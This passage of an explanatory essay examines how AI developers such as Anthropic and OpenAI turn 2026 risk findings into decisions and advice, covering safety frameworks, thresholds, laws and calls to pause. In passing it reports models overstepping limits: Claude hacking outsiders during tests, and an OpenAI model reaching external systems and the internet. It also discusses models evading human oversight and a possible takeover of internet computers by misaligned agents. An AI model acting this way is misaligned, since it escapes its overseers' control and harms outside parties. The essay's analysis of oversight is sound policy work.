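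Later work suggests that the risk is greater when a recommendation is partisan. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told some participants that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for US president. This made Donald Trump's supporters much less trusting of *Nature*, less likely to request its articles on vaccines, and less trusting of scientists in general. Biden's supporters trusted *Nature* only slightly more, if at all.

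Endorsing a candidate is very different from telling a minister that hospitals will overflow without a lockdown. But Zhang's results suggest that the people who disagree are the ones likely to lose trust. An average across the public can hide a large fall in their trust, and they may be the people a scientist most needs to persuade.

Surveys show more public support for scientists' involvement in policy than worries about scientists' advocacy would suggest. About half of the 71,922 people whom Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) agreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. This result doesn't show how those people would react to a recommendation they disliked.

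How a scientist recommends a policy may matter too. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (2024), Senja Post and Nils Bienzeisler compared two ways scientists can speak about political disputes. An "epistocrat", in their sense, presents a policy as though it followed from the science alone. Post and Bienzeisler found that scientists could reduce distrust by keeping scientific claims separate from political ones. A scientist can do this and still recommend a policy, for example by telling the minister, "The model shows that closing schools would cut infections by a fifth. I think that is worth the harm to children, but you may not."

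All these studies tested members of the public. A minister can question an adviser for an hour, compare her forecasts with what happened, and consult someone else if he suspects her motives. He may also punish unwelcome advice by not inviting her back, which no survey of the public would detect.

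## What must AI developers say and do after a risk assessment?

The scientists on SAGE could leave policy to ministers because choosing it was the ministers' job. AI developers don't have this separation of roles. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests a new model for dangerous abilities, it also interprets the results, decides whether to release the model, and earns the revenue if it does. Anthropic then advises governments on how to regulate AI.

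A dangerous test result can support advice to governments and rival developers as well as to the company's own managers. The company can make a good decision for itself and still omit advice that the others need.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts a dispute from October 2026 in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questioned what kind of company Anthropic was. Calvin pointed to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a developer's systems. He also cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In it, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, and it later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,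 answered by citing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Amodei's list is a reason to trust Anthropic more than a company that never gives anything up. But a senator can't tell from it whether advice on a particular bill is good, and the letter shows that a developer can also slant its account of what a finding means.

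### From a test to a decision

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a "system card" describing their tests and results. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards together. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to state in each report whether it thinks a model has crossed a danger threshold, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk, but not to recommend what anyone else should do.

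Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 shows how a developer treats a finding in such a document. The two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public release, while Mythos is for vetted partners. Among other things, Anthropic assessed whether the model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological or chemical weapon. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for this, CB-2, if it could substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

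In the most worrying test, six biologists were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a small sample, and all of them had the model, so the test doesn't show how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. In a separate trial, five teams planned catastrophic biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps.

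Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a weapon and might already replace the best human experts in a few areas.

The company then acted on the concern anyway by giving Fable new classifiers. These programs detect risky requests and divert advanced biology questions to a weaker model. The company kept its existing security against theft, known as ASL-3, although it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model.

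A recommendation could have been omitted at three points. One is the threshold, which a model meets only if it can *replace* a specialist. A model that only makes specialists much faster can fall below the threshold and still be dangerous. Anthropic avoided this problem by adding safeguards without waiting for the model to meet the threshold.

Anthropic did less well on security. For models above the threshold, its framework recommends protection roughly at "SL4", which the research institute RAND defines as enough to withstand most standard operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, so it didn't have to apply that recommendation. Yet its own finding about theft seems to support better security, or at least a date for achieving it. In the card's summary, Anthropic says only that protections are "under active development". Like the advice to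 repair the Surfside pool deck "in a timely fashion", this sets no date.

Advice to outsiders is the easiest to leave out. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's plan would have included giving policymakers recommendations on detecting such weapons early. The summary of the June findings explains what Anthropic will do but contains no advice for governments or other developers. A health minister who reads it learns that the risk is low but higher than for any previous model, and has to work out alone whether to spend more on disease surveillance. Anthropic may have briefed officials privately, but other readers can't tell from the summary whether it did.

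Some findings don't trigger any required action. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The change reflected recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. But the framework ties its measures to thresholds and has no rule for what should happen when the risk label rises by one step.

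Anthropic was much plainer in its April system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which included both the finding and the decision it supported. Anthropic wrote that the model's large increase in capabilities had led it to decide against general release, and that it would instead give the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

### "If a test shows X, we do Y"

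Safety frameworks are meant to prevent omissions by committing developers to a response before anyone knows the assessment's result. Anthropic calls such promises "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, the company will install specified safeguards. Managers who agreed to this in advance should find it harder to justify backing out when a profitable model is ready.

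There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy works. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy, in explaining its 2026 revision, with pushing the company to develop better classifiers and to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

A promised safeguard can fail in practice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic revised its February conclusion about the risk as a result. Its framework requires each risk report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one, so outsiders can learn about such failures, though only afterwards.

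A company can also weaken the link between its findings and its actions without breaking any promise. It can change the threshold for action, rewrite the required action, or decide that the evidence is inconclusive.

#### Moving the threshold

Anthropic revised the wording of its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the finding that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. It said the new wording was meant to match the threat more closely. A company should fix a threshold it discovers is badly drawn, and the timing doesn't show that the revision changed the finding. But readers can't tell whether it did unless the company applies both versions and publishes both results.

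The threshold for automated research has changed more often. It concerns AI that could do the work of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, because a model that helps to build its successor might start a process that humans can't follow. The company counts progress as dramatically faster when the rate doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve that. If each year used to bring three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain would be ninefold, and doubling the rate would raise it to 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

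In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old rate because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools brought it back up. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the observed rate hasn't changed. Anthropic reasons that a steady rate may well stay steady, whereas the threshold exists to catch self-reinforcing progress. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, though it allows a company to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

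#### Judging the evidence inconclusive

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out its older threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on the company's default. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so doubt led to more safeguards. Under the 2026 wording, a model crosses the automated research threshold if Anthropic determines that it has, so a model can now remain below the threshold when the evidence is unclear.

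METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the interval includes values both below and above 2, the figures can't establish whether Anthropic had reached a doubling.

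Anthropic's August risk report had put its models below the company's early warning threshold. According to Webull, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, and that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

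Anthropic still did not apply the threshold to its next major model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but accepted the company's judgement that the model fell short of CB-2. This makes the objection harder to dismiss than if it came from a critic who rejected every favourable verdict.

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, but would not have forced it to stop. METR was already reviewing this report. The larger loss is to readers, because a legislator would immediately understand the warning "We have crossed the line at which AI may start to accelerate itself", but not a dispute over whether 1.9 is close enough to 2.

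### Rewriting the action

The most important change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise from its safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic was originally to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

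Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could show that a model *might* be dangerous but were bad at settling whether it was. A long laboratory trial of biological risks gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Some safeguards that very capable models would need were also beyond any one company. The highest security level on RAND's scale, for instance, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

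The company mainly argued that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

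One of Calvin's complaints is that the revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop when the company couldn't provide assurance about risk. The critics have a good point about timing, because a promise to pause matters most when rivals are ahead and pausing is expensive. A company that drops the promise for those reasons no longer has it in the situations it was meant for.

But if a lone pause really would make the world more dangerous, as Anthropic argues, keeping the promise would be a mistake. The company says it considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was certain to meet them, which would have been less honest. Instead, it announced that it was changing the promise.

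The argument makes a better case for a conditional promise than for no promise, and Anthropic did make some conditional promises. It will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Both conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic decides whether they hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In what seems the most likely case, a close race among developers with uneven safeguards, the policy leaves a pause to Anthropic's discretion, though the company says it would "strongly consider" one.

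#### Does the new text separate plans from advice?

Anthropic's framework contains a table with one column for what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, and another for what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. An engineer who writes "close the bridge, and if you will not, impose a weight limit" does much the same thing. Readers can see that Anthropic's plans may fall short of what it thinks the situation calls for.

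For automated research, there is a wide gap between what the company plans to do and what it recommends. Its plans include ambitious security research, centralised records of its AI development, and regular tests of Claude's behaviour. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by powerful states and insiders as senior as the chief executive.

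The industry column calls on developers to make strong arguments for safety, but it still doesn't cover what a developer should do if it can't make one. The obvious answer is to stop until it can, and Anthropic uses the word "delay" when describing its own conditional promises. A legislator who reads only the table would have to supply that step, the one that would cost AI companies the most.

The plans aren't binding either. Anthropic calls them public goals and says it will grade its progress openly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal for automated testing of its biological weapons classifiers in October 2026, almost three months early. That is encouraging, but improving a test doesn't require a company to hold back a product.

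### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee.

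This arrangement makes someone responsible for stating a recommendation before anyone decides, so a manager who wants to ignore it has to overrule a colleague. Outsiders benefit only if they find out what the group recommended. If OpenAI published the group's advice beside each decision, as US government auditors publish an agency's reply beside their findings, readers could see where the decision differed from the advice.

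OpenAI changed the framework in 2026. In August, an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it rewrote its rules. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It also introduced "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

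Those reviews fill a gap in policies that focus on public release, because a model can do harm while only employees are using it. OpenAI also paused twice without waiting for its rivals, but both pauses were short, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do if a problem took a year to fix.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that reaches one of these levels, and does the same before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like Anthropic, it recommends security levels for the whole field and warns that the measures lose much of their value if only some developers adopt them.

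OpenAI gives most of its advice to outsiders in policy statements, separately from its test results. In one statement, it calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. The separation makes it harder to find out which results led to the advice, and legislators can't check whether the advice follows from them.

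### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the law covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500m. As signed, it requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send California's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

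The law requires developers to produce findings but mostly lets them decide how to respond. It doesn't set a level of risk above which a developer must stop. It makes a developer's own promises legally binding, but the developer can weaken those promises by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies can also choose which promises to put in the legally relevant document. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Calvin objects that the compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal use. In May 2026, OpenAI also introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says that this document applies the relevant parts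 of its Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents make compliance easier to check, but they also let a company advertise an ambitious policy while it answers to a regulator for a more modest one.

SB 53 could cover some omissions, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer's safety team advised delaying a model, and the company announced, "We have assessed this model and are comfortable releasing it." Leaving out the team's advice might make that statement misleading, much as hiding a lawyer's contrary advice can make a company's opinion misleading to investors. A developer that published the test results without expressing an opinion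 would face much less legal risk.

In Europe, the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further on decisions. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers of the most capable models a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set their own criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. They must explain the criteria to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, and send it a detailed report. They also publish a summary where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

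The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled. Under their own rules, US government auditors should recommend a remedy for the problems they find when feasible. If the accord's standards copied that rule, the accord could produce recommendations that the companies had not written themselves.

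| Rules | Findings | The developer's own decision | Advice to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Required, mostly as summaries | The developer must follow its own framework, which it can revise | Not required |
| EU code, safety chapter | Required in detail for the regulator, with a summary for the public where necessary | Signatories may proceed only if the risk is acceptable by criteria they set | Not required |
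| White House accord | Depends on what the auditors must report | Voluntary safety team and auditor | Not required |

None of the three requires a developer to tell governments or rivals what its findings imply they should do, so developers who warn others to act do so by choice. Leaving this voluntary may be right, because a law that forced companies to give policy advice would probably produce a lot of bland advice, and in some countries it would raise questions about compelled speech.

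### Reasons to report without recommending

Anthropic argues that uncertainty about thresholds weakens the case for asking others to act. It could no longer show that biological risks were low, but it couldn't show that they were high either, and it found that this made a poor argument for action across the industry. That may well be correct as a prediction about persuading politicians, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving out a recommendation, because Anthropic treated the same uncertainty as sufficient reason to install its own safeguards. A developer in that position can say, "We can't rule out that this model would help someone to build a weapon, so we have restricted it, and other developers with similar models should do the same."

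Secrecy is a better reason for withholding findings than for withholding advice. A detailed account of which steps in making a pathogen a model does well could help an attacker, and details of training methods could help a competitor. Recommending that models like this one be protected from theft by foreign states helps neither of them. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. A recommendation can be just as general. Readers then have to take it on trust, so it helps if somebody independent has seen the evidence. If the advice itself would reveal too much, such as a list of the chemicals that suppliers should watch, a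 developer can send it to officials privately and say publicly that it has done so.

Companies may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If the leading developers privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat that as a conspiracy to limit output, whatever their motives. Asking a government to impose a delay is legally safer, because US law has generally protected companies that lobby for legislation, even legislation that would hurt their competitors, since the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Noerr*. The legal risk of publicly advising rivals is somewhere between the two. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only major rival to collude on prices. A developer's lawyers might see a resemblance in "We'll slow down if you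 do", but not in "Every developer should test for this". Anthropic's conditional promises, which openly depend on what its competitors do, suggest that its lawyers will allow a good deal of such language.

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer's advice may serve the developer. A company with a large safety team might recommend rules that it already meets and that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. It might also recommend a federal law because that law would replace stricter state laws. Calvin suspected roughly this of Anthropic's draft bill. Officials who know this may discount everything the company says, including what is true.

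Withholding recommendations doesn't remove the bias, though, because the same interests affect which tests a company runs and how it describes the results. Governments can't simply ask somebody else either, since much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. A developer can make its advice easier to judge by stating how each proposal would affect its own business, and by including proposals that would cost it money. It can also let outsiders make some of the recommendations. Under its framework, Anthropic already asks external reviewers for recommendations on reducing risk, and promises not to restrict what they publish except to protect confidential information. Anthropic must currently commission such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that the company itself has judged to be over the automated research threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the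 company asks for one.

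## Did AI companies state the action their 2026 warnings implied?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published essays about where AI was heading. Both companies warned that people might lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Readers disagreed about what the companies wanted done. Some journalists reported a call for a pause, while some campaigners said the companies had carefully avoided making one.

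### June: an option to pause

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. They reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent in early 2025. They said full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

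Favaro and Clark argued that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. Developers would first need a way to check that their rivals had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if such checks existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would achieve much less because it would only change which company was ahead.

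Fortune's headline for Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) ended with "urges a global pause on development". Scientific American more accurately reported Anthropic's advice that companies "should be ready to slow down", which is a recommendation to prepare for a slowdown rather than to begin one.

In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, corrected the headlines. It also accused Anthropic of being deliberately vague so that worried people would hear concern and investors would hear ambition, without the company committing itself to anything. Part of its evidence was a CNN interview with Clark. Asked about the dangers of self-improving AI, Clark compared it to dropping "hundreds or thousands of new colleagues" into a newsroom. ControlAI said this sidestepped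 the danger of losing control. Asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, Clark replied, according to ControlAI, "We're going to keep building it."

Some readers replied that both quotations stopped too soon. Clark ended his first answer by asking how people would keep control of fleets of AI scientists much larger and faster than any before. In the second, he added that AI development was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and that people might one day want the brake. He had taken the same position in the essay. ControlAI quoted Clark accurately, but anyone who saw only those words would misjudge his answers.

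Another reply was that someone can coherently want the option to pause later without wanting a pause now. People who expect the present course to end in disaster will probably hear "option" as hedging. But someone who expects things to go well with sensible precautions isn't hiding a wish for a pause if they see the option as one of those precautions and think that pausing today would waste enormous benefits.

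The option to slow AI down has to exist by the time anyone needs it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was pessimistic about how fast governments move, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If he is right, governments that may want to slow AI down in a year or two should start preparing now.

Favaro and Clark's essay is weakest on this point. It asked nothing of governments, although the checks it described would need several countries to cooperate. It noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but proposed none of these. Anthropic said it would research verification, hold discussions with outsiders and publish the results. ControlAI was right that this committed the company to very little, and the company predicted that it would pause ("we expect that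 we would") without promising to. But Anthropic's omission was narrower than ControlAI suggested. The company didn't ask governments to start work on verification, although its own analysis supported asking them.

OpenAI took a similar position four days later in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). In the same essay, they made building an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's goals. The two aims are compatible, but Altman and Pachocki expected AI research by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. A reader would want to know what "when needed" meant for a company trying to automate that research.

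### July: an appeal to the US government

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By endorsing the statement, Anthropic and OpenAI finally made a specific request of the US government.

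The signers wanted different outcomes. Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Another colleague opposed stopping. A joint statement can only recommend what all its signers accept, so it may be much weaker than what some of them believe. Gao misled nobody by signing the letter, because he also published his own view.

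Some critics suspected the signers of wanting to hype their products or shut out competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed the other signers he knew were sincere. This is a good answer to the charge of hidden motives, but sincere people can still leave some of their views unstated.

Nate Soares, who had already argued for more courage in talking about AI, welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, it would close immediately, and nobody would begin by saying that it could create better commutes. He objected especially to the phrase "emerging risks", because he suspected that officials would take it to mean AI models that hack other companies, while the signers meant machines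 that could replace humanity.

Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, and defended it as a way to get more signatures. That defence is risky, because if the signers chose the phrase so that officials would take it to mean something milder, they tried to mislead officials as well as leaving something out. But the statement's previous sentence mentioned AI beyond human control, so a careful official would have known that the signers weren't worried only about hacking.

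Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred this wording, but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signers away.

### September: plainer warnings

Pachocki went further in his 6 September essay, *An Alien Mind*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026), he wanted labs to slow down voluntarily until the industry had safety standards, and governments to make coordination a priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* also quotes his call for "extreme caution".

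Here the recommendation follows directly from the warning, and labs can act on it without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, three days before. But it had paused Astra's training for about two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, argues that the public needs to understand how AI is speeding up research inside the labs. It includes measurements of how OpenAI's staff use AI, which gave outsiders some means of checking the warning.

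Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

If Coxon is right, these executives understate the danger, and perhaps also what they think should be done about it. Like the campaigners who made similar accusations in 2023, he didn't name them, so outsiders can't check his claim. But he was better placed to know than the campaigners were, because he had worked at both companies. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*, he also left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had little to gain from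 exaggerating how powerful its products were.

Coxon's accusation was limited. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to win would do later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon didn't call either company's safety work fake. Coxon hoped US labs would agree to slow down together, and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

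Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He added that the risk from current models was low.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei made the fullest recommendation so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

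Amodei also said who should act. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would work with their governments to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Those governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that "pacing" didn't mean halting. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access.

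In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially since Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares. Amodei could answer that he had asked governments to impose the evaluators on every leading company. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, raised the more awkward objection that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits. A legislator who reads a company's essay in favour of oversight and then meets its lobbyist, who opposes oversight, has received conflicting recommendations from the same adviser, and may reasonably suspect that the company wants what the lobbyist asks for.

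### October and November: limits and delays

Bengio's October call for safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies was aimed at individuals. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement criticises Anthropic's conduct more than its advice. Whether the conduct contradicts the advice depends on what would happen if Anthropic dropped out of the race.

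OpenAI became more specific about when to stop. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI to an agreed standard, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Developers would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

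This supplied the kind of trigger that was missing in June. But People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that Altman and Brockman wanted shared limits, partly so that careful companies wouldn't lose ground to careless ones. A government would still want to know whether OpenAI would stop at the first limit if a rival refused to stop.

Amodei published a second essay the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted the law to stop companies from training or releasing models beyond certain capabilities unless safety had improved to match. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him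 as calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

Anthropic had already started waiting 14 days, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted these delays, so it evidently doesn't think every step it takes alone is useless or ruinous. That weakens any general claim that competition leaves it no choice, although a short delay is little evidence of whether it could stop for years.

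| Text | Risk stated | Action recommended | To whom | What the company undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | People may lose control of self-improving AI | Create the option to slow or pause | Nobody in particular | To study verification; expected to pause if others verifiably did |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | Catastrophe, as AI research by AI sets the pace | Set up a body that can slow development "when needed" | The international community | Nothing concrete, according to ControlAI |
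| Pachocki, September | Monitoring and alignment are inadequate for much more scaling at full speed | Slow down until standards exist | Labs and governments | OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold |
| Amodei, September | AI agents could take over much of the internet's computers | Slow the growth of capabilities | Companies and governments | To admit outside evaluators |
| Altman and Brockman, November | AI may become too advanced to control | Agree on limits and prove safeguards before passing each | Other developers | To put human control ahead of building superintelligence |
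| Amodei, November | Misuse and loss of control | Pass laws on testing, evaluators and speed | Congress | To delay training by at least six weeks |

By November, both companies were recommending much more than they had in June, but neither had recommended that everybody stop. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable".

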